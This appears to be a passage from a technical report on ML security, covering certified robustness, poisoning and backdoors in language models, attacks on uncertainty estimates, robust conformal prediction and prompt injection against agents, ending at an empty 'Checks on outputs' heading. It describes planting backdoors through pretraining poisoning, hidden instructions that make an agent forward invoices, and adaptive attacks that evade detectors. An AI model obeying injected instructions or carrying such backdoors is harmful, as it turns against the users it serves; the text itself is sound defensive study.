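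The proof depends on how quickly the vote can shift. If the attacker changes the input slightly, the noisy copies of the old and new versions still overlap a great deal, so the shares of the vote cannot differ much. Let s be the share of noisy copies that get the top answer, and let Φ⁻¹ convert a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 99% becomes 2.326. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, give the rule that a change of length ε lowers Φ⁻¹(s) by at most ε/σ. (The length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.)

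The top answer keeps its majority as long as Φ⁻¹(s) stays above zero. If p is a lower bound on the original share, the answer cannot change while Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ > 0. The certified radius, the length below which no change can alter the answer, is therefore

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R = 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16. After a change of length 1, Φ⁻¹(s) is at least 2.326 − 2 = 0.326, so the top answer keeps at least 63% of the vote.

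The operator has to estimate p, the true share, from a finite number of copies. The chance that n copies all agree is pⁿ. If they do all agree, setting pⁿ to 0.1% and solving for p gives a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence.

| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Lower bound p | R with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
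| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Using ten times as many copies increases the radius by only 0.3 to 0.5. With 1,000 copies per file, the imagined detector would need 10 million evaluations a day instead of 10,000. More noise would increase R for the same p, but it would also hide more of the information in the input, so accuracy and p tend to fall.

The certificate covers a smaller change to each number in an input when the change is spread over more numbers. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of length 1.16 spread evenly over them moves each by 1.16/√3,072 = 0.021, or about 5 levels out of 255. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 numbers, so the same length of change moves each by less than one level. Massena and colleagues cite theoretical work that found a similar weakness in high dimensions.

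Some certificates avoid noisy copies of the input by using networks with a known limit on how fast their scores can change. If the gap between the top two scores is m and can shrink by at most L per unit of change in the input, no change smaller than m/L can alter the answer. This takes one evaluation, but the limit has to be built into the network.

A certificate shows that the answer will stay the same, not that it is right. A malicious file that the detector classifies as harmless with high confidence can have a large certified radius. The proof also assumes that the attacker did not tamper with the training data, and it does not apply to changes longer than R.

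Adding random noise to a program's code would usually break the program, so the operator would have to add noise to measured features such as file size instead. But the criminal in the threat model could still change those features by more than R. Other kinds of randomness give other guarantees. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe an earlier method of theirs that hides random pixels instead of adding noise. For the median ImageNet image, it certified the answer against any change to 16 pixels.

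### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Language models first learn from very large collections of web text, in a stage called pretraining. Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make larger models harder to poison. In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents mattered, rather than their percentage of the text.

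Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models proportionally more clean text and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data. The documents planted a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured the backdoor's effect by the rise in perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise above 50 as a success.

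The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but at none with 100. With 250, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models but only 0.00016% for the largest. The pattern also held when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples). Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how well a given number of poisoned ones worked.

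Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the study did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The figure of 250 documents therefore comes from one kind of backdoor, and other attacks may need more or fewer.

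Two studies from 2026 looked at what happens before and after pretraining. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of simulated comments, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters:

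0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.13%

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, which the researchers consider feasible with automation. The estimate relies on one public set of filters, and websites' protections against automated posting could lower the rate.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor. When this text made up 0.1% of the data, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After post-training on clean data, the difference fell from 19 percentage points to 2.6. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, it fell from 18.6 points to 7.4.

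Hu, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) found the opposite relation to size in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They used poisoned text, which made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, to plant a backdoor that made an agent run an attacker's command, then put the models through several stages of clean post-training. The attack success rates in the table are the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

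| Parameters | Trigger occurs in the user's own request | Attacker plants the trigger in other material |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never produced the command without the trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Clean post-training may also correct a general preference more easily than a response to a trigger, because ordinary examples rarely contain the trigger.

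In this study, an attack rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. With 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command for 1.4% of prompts containing a planted trigger. This result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that harmful actions by an agent are harder to plant than gibberish. Even so, a developer cannot rely on post-training to remove a backdoor.

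### Provenance and filtering

A provenance record lists each training example's source, collection date and labeller, and the model versions that used it. The record should also include a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the example.

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an older finding that, for about $60, an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images. Such datasets can list web addresses instead of containing the images, so someone who later takes over an address can change what developers download. A hash of the original image, recorded at the start, would reveal the substitution, but it would not help if that image was already poisoned.

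Graf and colleagues propose giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, filtering comments separately from the main text, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. The operator of the imagined detector could likewise give less weight to files from new customer accounts than to files its own analysts collected. The records also help after an attack, when the operator has to find and remove everything from a compromised source.

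Filters screen for poisoned examples by their content or their effect on the model. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) divides defences into those that remove suspicious examples before training, those that reduce their influence during training, and those that examine or repair the model afterwards.

Filtering can fail completely when poisoned examples look normal. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and set its anomaly detectors to flag the most suspicious 2%. Most filter configurations found none of the poisoned examples, while flagging 2% at random would have found about two.

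*TraceGuard* (2026) reports better results with a filter for collections of images and text. The filter looks for patterns that many examples share, since poisoned examples have to push the model in the same direction. It suppressed a range of attacks in tests with 19 attack configurations and kept substantially more clean data than some competing filters. However, it removed examples from collections that contained no poison, and the paper lists adaptive attacks as a remaining weakness.

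The percentage of poisoned documents a filter catches is hard to interpret without knowing how many the attacker can plant. A filter that catches 90% would reduce 250 poisoned documents to 25, well below the 100 that were too few for the attack to succeed in the study by Souly and colleagues. If the attacker planted 5,000, the same filter would leave 500.

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker must choose the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. This advantage is smaller for a system that retrains regularly. The imagined detector retrains every week, so an attacker could plant some files, see how the next version treats them and adjust the following batch.

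### Feedback that becomes training data

Users can also poison the training data through ordinary feedback. Suppose customers can report that the detector wrongly blocked a harmless file, and the operator adds each reported file to the training data with the label "harmless". A criminal could then report malware as harmless, and the next version of the detector might learn to let it through.

It is safer to treat a report as a reason for an analyst to examine the file than as a label. The operator can hold reported files for 30 days and scan them again before using them. It can also keep a test set from trusted sources, free of customer feedback, and compare each new version with the previous one on that set before release. This comparison can reveal general damage or a new failure to detect some known malware, but it will probably miss a backdoor.

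A limit on each account's reports helps only if it applies to the account's total contribution. Under a limit of five reports a week, one person with 25 accounts could add 125 reports a week to the training set, or almost 20,000 over three years. A limit of five reports per account in the whole training set would keep that person to 125 in total.

Attackers can tamper with the preference data used to train language models, in which people choose the better of two answers. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) altered 10% of a preference dataset to make models mention particular subjects, such as a company. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model. When they divided the data among 20 models that voted on each word, the rate fell to 5.7%. Voting lowered the success rate in every case they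 tested.

### Certificates from separate slices of data

Voting can also provide a proof of robustness to poisoned training data. Levine and Feizi divide the training data into k slices that do not overlap, train a separate model on each, and return the answer with the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each record to a slice based only on that record's contents, so adding a record cannot move any other record to a different slice. Training on the same slice must also always produce the same model.

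An added or removed record affects one slice and can therefore change only one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning answer to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the number of records that cannot change the answer is

(n₁ − n₂) / 2, rounded down

Suppose 1,000 models vote 700 to 300 that a file is malicious. The lead is 400, so adding or removing 200 records could at worst produce a 500 to 500 tie. The certificate therefore covers 200 such changes if ties are resolved as "malicious", but only 199 if they are resolved as "harmless". Altering an existing record counts as removing one and adding another, and may affect two slices, so the limits fall to 100 and 99 altered records respectively.

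An ordinary deep ensemble has no such guarantee because all its members train on the same data, so one poisoned record could affect every vote. The certificate also covers backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this guarantee assumes the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data.

Each model is trained on only a small part of the data, which reduces accuracy. In the original tests on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the results depended strongly on what the attacker could change.

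| What the attacker can change | Slices | Accuracy | Changes tolerated for at least half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or remove images | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Add or remove images | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Add or remove images | 1,000 | 44.5% | None, because over half the answers were wrong |
| Change labels only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| Change labels only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

If the attacker can change only labels, every model can learn general features from all the images and take labels only from its own slice of the data. This explains why accuracy fell so little. An operator who collects files independently but gets labels from outsiders could use this version.

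The certificate's limit applies to all poisoned records in the training set, whenever they arrived. An attacker who got ten files a day into the imagined detector's data would reach the limit of 200 in 20 days. The operator could instead keep each customer account's records in a single slice. The limit of 200 would then apply to accounts, however many files each one submitted. This works only if the provenance records are reliable, and it may make the slices less equal in size.

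Ghitu and Wicker extended voting certificates to language models in February 2026. They divided 50,000 examples of an agent choosing tools into 500 slices and fine-tuned a copy of a small language model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent choose another valid tool. The voting system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. On a single processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, although running all the models in parallel would remove most of the delay. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the system about six times faster but lowered its accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples.

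Longer answers are harder to certify because changing one token can change everything after it. With the preference data split into 20 slices, basic voting guaranteed about the first six tokens against one poisoned record, but less than one token on average against nine. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also certify that an attacker cannot make the model produce a particular harmful phrase, which is easier than proving that no word will change.

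The 500 models all started from the same pretrained model, and the certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. A backdoor planted during pretraining, like the one Hu and colleagues studied, could affect all 500 votes.

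## Using uncertainty to detect attacks, and protecting the uncertainty estimate itself

Some attacks will get past adversarial training, and an operator might hope to detect them from the model's own uncertainty. The argument is that an attacked input is unlike the training data, so few examples constrain the model's output on it. Epistemic uncertainty should therefore rise, and the referral rule should send the input to a person.

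Early detectors built on this idea did badly against adaptive attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated ten published detectors with attacks designed to fool both the classifier and the detector. The detector that used Monte Carlo dropout to measure uncertainty was the hardest of the ten to evade, but it also failed.

Even when uncertainty rises, it is weak evidence of an attack. Only about 2% of the inputs on which the commercial phishing detector was highly uncertain were deliberate evasions. High uncertainty therefore justifies referring a file for review, but not accusing the customer who sent it.

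### When attacks raise or lower uncertainty

Suppose the imagined detector gives a file a 99% probability of being malicious, and a criminal changes the file in steps until that probability is close to zero.

| Probability that the file is malicious | More likely answer | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Malicious | 0.056 |
| 70% | Malicious | 0.611 |
| 50% | Neither | 0.693 |
| 30% | Harmless | 0.611 |
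| 1% | Harmless | 0.056 |
| 0.1% | Harmless | 0.008 |

If the criminal stops as soon as the answer changes, the detector's prediction has close to the maximum entropy and an analyst will probably see the file. If the criminal continues, the detector ends up wrong and more confident than it was at the start. When a file starts at 60/40, the prediction already has an entropy of 0.673 nats, so a strong push towards either answer will lower the entropy.

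Attacks can make CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text descriptions, both less accurate and less uncertain. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) ran three strong attacks on 16 datasets, changing each colour value by at most one level out of 255. Average accuracy fell from 64% to between 0.5% and 4%, depending on the attack. The entropy of the predictions also fell on most of the datasets, so a rule that refers the most uncertain images for review would tend to choose ordinary images before attacked ones.

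This is direct evidence against using a single model's entropy to detect attacks, but weaker evidence against using disagreement within an ensemble, which the study did not measure. Lu and colleagues split CLIP's uncertainty into two parts with an evidential formula and found that attacks could distort both, but the formula computes both parts from the same scores.

Fine-tuning CLIP to give similar evidence for an image and its attacked version largely corrected the fall in uncertainty and raised average accuracy under AutoAttack to 31%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 64% to 54%.

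A July 2026 benchmark by Sournac and colleagues seems at first to support the hopeful argument. The table shows their results for one standard adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one.

| Test images | Accuracy | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85% | 0.87 |
| After a 100-step attack | 54% | 0.78 |
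| After AutoAttack | 52% | 0.97 |

Uncertainty separated right from wrong answers worse than usual under the 100-step attack and almost perfectly under AutoAttack. Much of the difference probably comes from which images each attack changes. The standard AutoAttack software returns the original image unless it finds a change that makes the model wrong. The images that the model still classifies correctly are therefore unchanged, and the model was confident about most of them from the start. The 100-step attack changes every image, which also reduces the model's confidence in its right answers.

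A high detection score may therefore mean little if the attack left many inputs alone, stopped once the answer changed or made no attempt to reduce uncertainty. A better test measures the error that remains after referral:

undetected error under attack = E[ max L(f(x′), y) × A(x′) ]

Here A(x′) is 1 if the system answers x′ and 0 if the system refers x′. The attacker now has to find a version of the input that the system answers wrongly but with enough confidence to avoid referral.

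### Attacks on the estimate

An attacker can also target the uncertainty estimate without changing the answer. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes over-confidence attacks, which lower the estimated uncertainty, from under-confidence attacks, which raise it. An attacker who shifts the estimate in the same direction for every input does not need to know the right answers.

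Attackers can hide a detector's errors by lowering its reported uncertainty. With the illustrative costs used earlier, the operator releases files with less than a 1% chance of being malicious, refers those between 1% and 80%, and blocks the rest. Suppose the detector gives a malicious file a 5% chance, so an analyst would examine it. If a criminal lowers that estimate to 0.5%, the operator releases the file. "Harmless" is the more likely answer both before and after the change, so a test that counts only changed answers would record no attack.

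An attacker can flood the reviewers by raising the system's uncertainty. If someone submits 300 harmless files that the system gives between a 1% and an 80% chance of being malicious, reviewing them takes 50 hours, but the five analysts have only 40 hours a day between them. The operator might respond by raising the price of review in the referral rule from $10 to $20, which moves the lower threshold from 1% to 2%. A malicious file with an estimated chance of 1.5% would then go through without review, so a criminal could cause the flood to get such a file through.

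The operator can limit the damage by capping each account's share of the review queue and holding the excess files instead of releasing them. As with repeated evasion attempts, this works only if the operator can link accounts that belong to the same person.

### Whether adversarial training protects the estimate

Adversarial training targets wrong answers, but Ledda and colleagues argue that it also makes uncertainty harder to manipulate. Their theory covers two possible answers and unlimited data. Let z be the true probability of one answer, and let β be how far an attacker can move the model's probability for it. Ordinary training leads the model to predict z. Adversarial training minimises the loss after the attacker has reduced the probability of whichever answer is correct:

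−z ln(α − β) − (1 − z) ln(1 − α − β)

The best prediction is then

α = z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 90% and β = 10 percentage points, α is 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 82%. The entropy of the prediction rises from 0.325 to 0.471 nats, so an attacker who wants a confident prediction has to move it further. An attacker who wants maximum uncertainty has to bring the input to the boundary between the two answers, and adversarial training also makes that harder. However, the model becomes underconfident on ordinary inputs, so more of them will be referred under a fixed confidence threshold.

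Ledda and colleagues tested 23 adversarially trained models from RobustBench on 8,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they searched for the changes that gave the lowest and highest entropy, and called the difference the uncertainty span. Average spans on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 nats, out of a possible 2.30, excluding one model whose design interferes with the kind of attack they used. On ImageNet, average spans ranged from 1.35 to 2.27 nats, out of a possible 6.91.

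A small span does not make an estimate useful, since a model that always gave every answer the same probability would have a span of zero. The CIFAR-10 model with the span of 0.34 was very underconfident, and its accuracy on ordinary images exceeded its average confidence by 39 percentage points.

Over-confidence attacks left most of the CIFAR-10 models underconfident or close to calibrated. Four of the eight ImageNet models became overconfident, by 12 to 28 percentage points.

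The researchers also tested directly whether entropy could still pick out unfamiliar images under attack. They mixed 800 images from classes absent from the training data with 8,000 familiar ones. Before the attack, entropy picked out the unfamiliar images with a ROC AUC of 0.82 to 0.84 for the six models tested. After over-confidence attacks on the unfamiliar images, the AUC fell to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five of the models and to 0.35 for the sixth, which usually gave unfamiliar images lower entropy than familiar ones. This failure would have been hard to predict from the sixth model's accuracy under ordinary attacks, which was 64%, not far below the 66% to 71% of the other five.

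Adversarial training therefore gives partial protection. Undefended models did worse in earlier results cited by Ledda and colleagues, where small changes could make a model more certain about unfamiliar images than about any familiar one. The new tests used only one type of attack, so a stronger attack might find wider spans. They also measured uncertainty only by entropy and did not cover disagreement within an ensemble.

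### Referral under attack

An operator who relies on referral cares about errors that the system makes and does not refer. Sournac and colleagues measure their share of all cases, averaged over every possible referral threshold. To see how accuracy and ranking affect this number, draw two cases at random and use the second one's confidence as the threshold. The first case is an undetected error if it is wrong and has higher confidence than the second. With accuracy a and ROC AUC r, the chance of this is

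undetected errors = (1 − a) × [ a(1 − r) + (1 − a)/2 ]

The first term in the brackets applies when the second case is right, and the other applies when it is wrong and either order is equally likely. For the standard network in the earlier table, the formula gives 2.8% on ordinary images and 15.9% after the 100-step attack. If the ranking had stayed as good as on ordinary images, the result under attack would have been 13.7%. Most of the increase therefore came from more errors, and worse ranking added about 2 percentage points.

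The benchmark also introduces EV-AT, a method that trains an evidential network to give similar evidence for an image and its attacked version. The trained network was 88% accurate on ordinary images. After the 100-step attack, its accuracy was 59% and undetected errors averaged 13.6%. About four-fifths of the improvement over the standard network came from fewer errors. The ranking hardly changed, with a ROC AUC of 0.79 instead of 0.78.

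Referral can take a lot of review time under attack. In one set of AutoAttack tests, three strong earlier methods could answer only 18% to 26% of the images themselves with the risk of error held at 5%. An operator who cannot tell which inputs an attacker has changed would have to apply the same strict threshold to unaltered inputs too. These attacks tried only to cause wrong answers, and an attack that also tried to avoid referral could do more damage.

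### Prediction sets that allow for changed inputs

The robust version of conformal prediction guarantees that the prediction set contains the true answer at the chosen rate even if an attacker changes each new input by up to a small distance r.

One way to achieve this is to combine split conformal prediction with randomized smoothing. Zargarbashi and colleagues add random noise with standard deviation σ once to each calibration case and once to each new case. Their proof has three steps:

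1. The noisy cases are still exchangeable, so the ordinary guarantee holds for inputs that nobody has attacked.
2. Suppose the set for a particular case contains the true answer with probability b over the random noise. As in ordinary randomized smoothing, a change of length r can reduce this to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) − r/σ), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given position.
3. This lower limit is a convex function of b, so its average over all cases is at least as high as the limit calculated from the average b.

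To keep 90% coverage under attack, the operator therefore calibrates for a higher rate:

calibration rate = Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.9) + r/σ )

The table shows the result for σ = 0.5 and 999 calibration cases.

| Length of change r | Calibration rate | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 900th smallest score |
| 0.125 | 93.7% | 938th |
| 0.25 | 96.3% | 963rd |
| 0.5 | 98.9% | 989th |
| 1 | 99.95% | None, so every set contains every answer |

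This protection makes the prediction sets larger. In the earlier example with malware families, the 900th score was 0.85, so the set included every family with a probability of at least 15%. If the 989th score is 0.97, the threshold falls to 3%. A file with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 6% and 4% then gets a set of four families instead of two. For r = 1, the operator would need more than 1,900 calibration cases to get a cut-off at all. The noise can also make the model less accurate, which enlarges the sets further.

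The method needs one evaluation per file, or 10,000 a day for the imagined detector. Zargarbashi and colleagues report that its sets are similar in size to those from an earlier method, which needed at least 70 to 110 evaluations per input.

The saving comes with a weaker guarantee. Earlier methods guarantee that if the ordinary set contains the true answer for the unchanged input, the robust set will still contain it after the change. The newer method guarantees coverage only on average over the cases and the random noise, and an attacker who knew the noise in advance could break that guarantee.

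The average can hide large differences between cases. Suppose half the files have a 100% chance of coverage and the other half 80%, which averages 90%. With r/σ = 1, the limit stays at 100% for the first half but falls to 44% for the second. The average limit is 72%, higher than the 61% the formula gives when every file has a 90% chance, but nearly all of the drop is in files that were already difficult.

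### Poisoned calibration data

An attacker who can alter the calibration data can make prediction sets too small. Unchecked customer reports are a risk in calibration as well as in training. If the detector rates some malware as harmless and a false report confirms that label, the record gets a low score and lowers the cut-off.

The operator can allow for this if an attacker could have altered at most k records. Altering k scores can move at most k of them from above the correct cut-off to below it. If up to 50 of the 999 records may be false, the 950th smallest score in the altered data is at least as high as the correct 900th score, so using it as the cut-off restores the 90% guarantee. The sets become about as large as those for a 95% target on clean data.

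With 999 records, this works for at most 99 altered ones, because allowing for another would require a 1,000th score, which doesn't exist. Protecting against changed inputs uses up the same margin. With r/σ = 1, the cut-off is already the 989th score, which leaves room for only ten altered records. With 9,999 records, the operator could allow for the changed inputs and 50 altered records by using the 9,938th score.

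The conformal guarantee holds for any model, so a model trained on poisoned data still reaches the target rate on ordinary files if the calibration data are clean. The guarantee does not cover files that contain a backdoor's trigger, because the calibration data do not represent them.

### What an average guarantee allows

Even when the calibration data is clean and no inputs have been changed, 90% coverage means that the prediction sets for 1,000 of the detector's 10,000 daily files may omit the true answer. All 100 malicious files could be among those 1,000.

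This can happen without any unusual bad luck, because rare files are often the hard ones. A system that returned the set "harmless" for every file would reach 99% coverage. If the overall error target is α and a share π of files is malicious, the guarantee ensures coverage of malicious files of only

1 − α/π, or zero if this is negative

| Overall coverage | Sets that may omit the true answer each day | Malicious files certain to have a correct set |
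|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 0 of 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 99.5% | 50 | 50 of 100 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 90 of 100 |

The numbers are daily averages. An operator relying only on the overall rate would need 99.9% coverage to be sure of covering 90% of the malicious files. Calibrating separately on malicious files gives the same protection with a 90% target, but any allowance for altered records must then be made within a smaller set of calibration records.

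The same problem then recurs among the malicious files. At 90% coverage, the sets for ten of the 100 malicious files may omit "malicious", and a criminal with one account can submit ten files a day. If those are the ten files missed each day, the detector meets its target for malware every day without ever detecting that criminal's files. Calibrating separately for that criminal's files would require labelled examples, which the operator does not have until someone has caught a few.

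## Protecting language-model agents from injected instructions

An attacker may be able to hijack an agent just by writing a sentence where the agent will read it, whereas getting past the malware detector requires altering a file. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message contains white text on a white background telling the agent to forward recent invoices to another address. The user can't see the text, but the agent reads it with the rest of the message and may forward the invoices.

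### Why the attack works

When a language model processes an email, the software around the model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email into a single sequence of tokens. Markers can show where each part begins, but nothing forces the model to treat the email only as information.

Databases once had a similar weakness, because attackers could type commands into a web form that expected a name. Developers fixed it by sending the command and the data separately. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that this remedy doesn't carry over to language models because ordinary language lacks the strict grammar that lets database software tell commands from data. *AutoPI* (2026) describes a growing view that developers can contain prompt injection but will probably never eliminate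 it.

The agent has to ignore the injected line and use the rest of the email. It should not refuse to continue, because the user's request is legitimate and the agent needs the email to fulfil it.

The risk from injected instructions depends on how much of the task the user leaves unspecified. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests into three kinds. A user can specify everything ("change my address to 1234 Maple Street"), leave details to a document ("pay the bill in this file"), or leave the action itself to a document ("do everything on my to-do list"). Against an undefended agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases with the third kind, compared with 43.3% and 63.9% for the first two.

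### Training the agent

To make an agent resist injections, developers usually run an automated attack tool against it, then train it on every injection that works. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on more working injections gives a better defence. They ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against a small model, Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

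The researchers then trained agents on each collection, either by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, or by having them copy recorded good behaviour. They tested each agent with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that the most successful attack hijacked. It also includes a third collection, from the researchers' own tool.

| Model and training method | PISmith | RL-Hammer | PIPETTE's attack tool |
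|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 47.5% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, copying | 20.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 12.5% | 15.0% | 2.5% |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups. Most of the evidence comes from the first row, where the attacks hijacked 19 tasks instead of 11. The other gaps are one or two tasks, and on Llama-8B the two collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 injections). The 40 tasks were also unusually hard. The team chose them because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*).

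The researchers' explanation is that an attack tool tends to reuse the first trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so a tool can satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PIPETTE's attack tool instead earns an extra reward for new techniques:

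extra reward = success × (1 − explained)

Success is 1 if the injection worked and 0 if it didn't. A language model grades how fully the techniques already on file explain the injection, from 0 to 1. A working injection scores 1 minus that grade, so a grade of 0.25 gives a score of 0.75, and a reworded copy of a known technique scores close to 0. The tool periodically adds new techniques to the file, so repeating them no longer scores well. The tool's collection gave the lowest rate in every row of the table even though it was also the largest, so size alone does no harm.

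PIPETTE also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the material it has just read contains an instruction and whether every planned action serves the user's request. Training also scores each token the agent writes by comparing its probability when the agent is told to ignore the injection with its probability when the agent is told to obey it. A token with a probability of 60% in the first case and 20% in the second scores ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10, before some adjustments, so training makes it more likely.

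With both parts in place, five standard attacks succeeded on average on less than 0.5% of 420 tasks for three models, and on 2.24% for a fourth, GPT-OSS-20B. An attacker that revised its injections over about 250 tries hijacked between 0% and 10% of the 40 hard tasks on the three models tested this way, compared with between 7.5% and 92.5% before training. Qwen3-4B completed 63 of 97 ordinary tasks after training, compared with 60 before. The attacker that revised its injections used a model with only 4 billion parameters, so an attacker with a stronger model might succeed more often.

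### What system cards report

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI reported in an August 2026 system card update that direct attacks by a user on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in about 0.05% of attempts. Instructions hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 3.77% of attempts on Sol and, for two other versions of the model, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. These figures are averages over OpenAI's test environments and do not measure the chance of a breach in real use.

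The success of an injection attack can depend more on the setting and the number of attempts than on the choice of model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

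In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The result predates Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### Detectors on inputs

A detector is usually a small classifier that screens each email, web page or file before the agent reads it. It works with any agent and adds little delay. In the PIPETTE tests, the PIGuard detector added 1.0 to 1.5 seconds per task.

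The main weakness of detectors, according to a June paper on task alignment by He and colleagues, is that they judge whether a text resembles known injections, so an attacker can keep the same goal and change the wording. In the AutoDojo tests, PIGuard stopped every standard attack. But when the attacker revised the attacks over six rounds, learning only which injections had worked, they succeeded in 28.0% of cases with GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On GPT-4o-mini, the rate was 54.2% for the vaguest user requests and 17.3% for fully specified ones. If the user has asked the agent to do whatever a list contains, a harmful entry can look like any other item on it.

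Some attacks leave nothing suspicious in what the detector examines. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, gave web agents pages with ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a request to sign in again. The harmful address behind the button appeared in the page's code but not in the screenshot. With up to ten rounds of revision, the attacks achieved their final goal about 92% of the time, averaged over 10 defence configurations for one type of agent and 11 for another. The defences included screenshot detectors and checks on the agent's proposed actions, so checking actions gives little protection if the model judging them has incomplete information.

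Developers can also write warnings into the agent's instructions. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo et al., 2026) tested this with agents that work through the command line. On a set of cases where attacks often succeeded, warnings reduced the share of hijacked runs from 58.2% to 14.3%, while general chat-safety classifiers left it at about 44%. The attacks came from a prepared list of 56 scenarios, so the test did not show how well the warnings would work against an attacker who revised the attacks.

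### Checks on outputs

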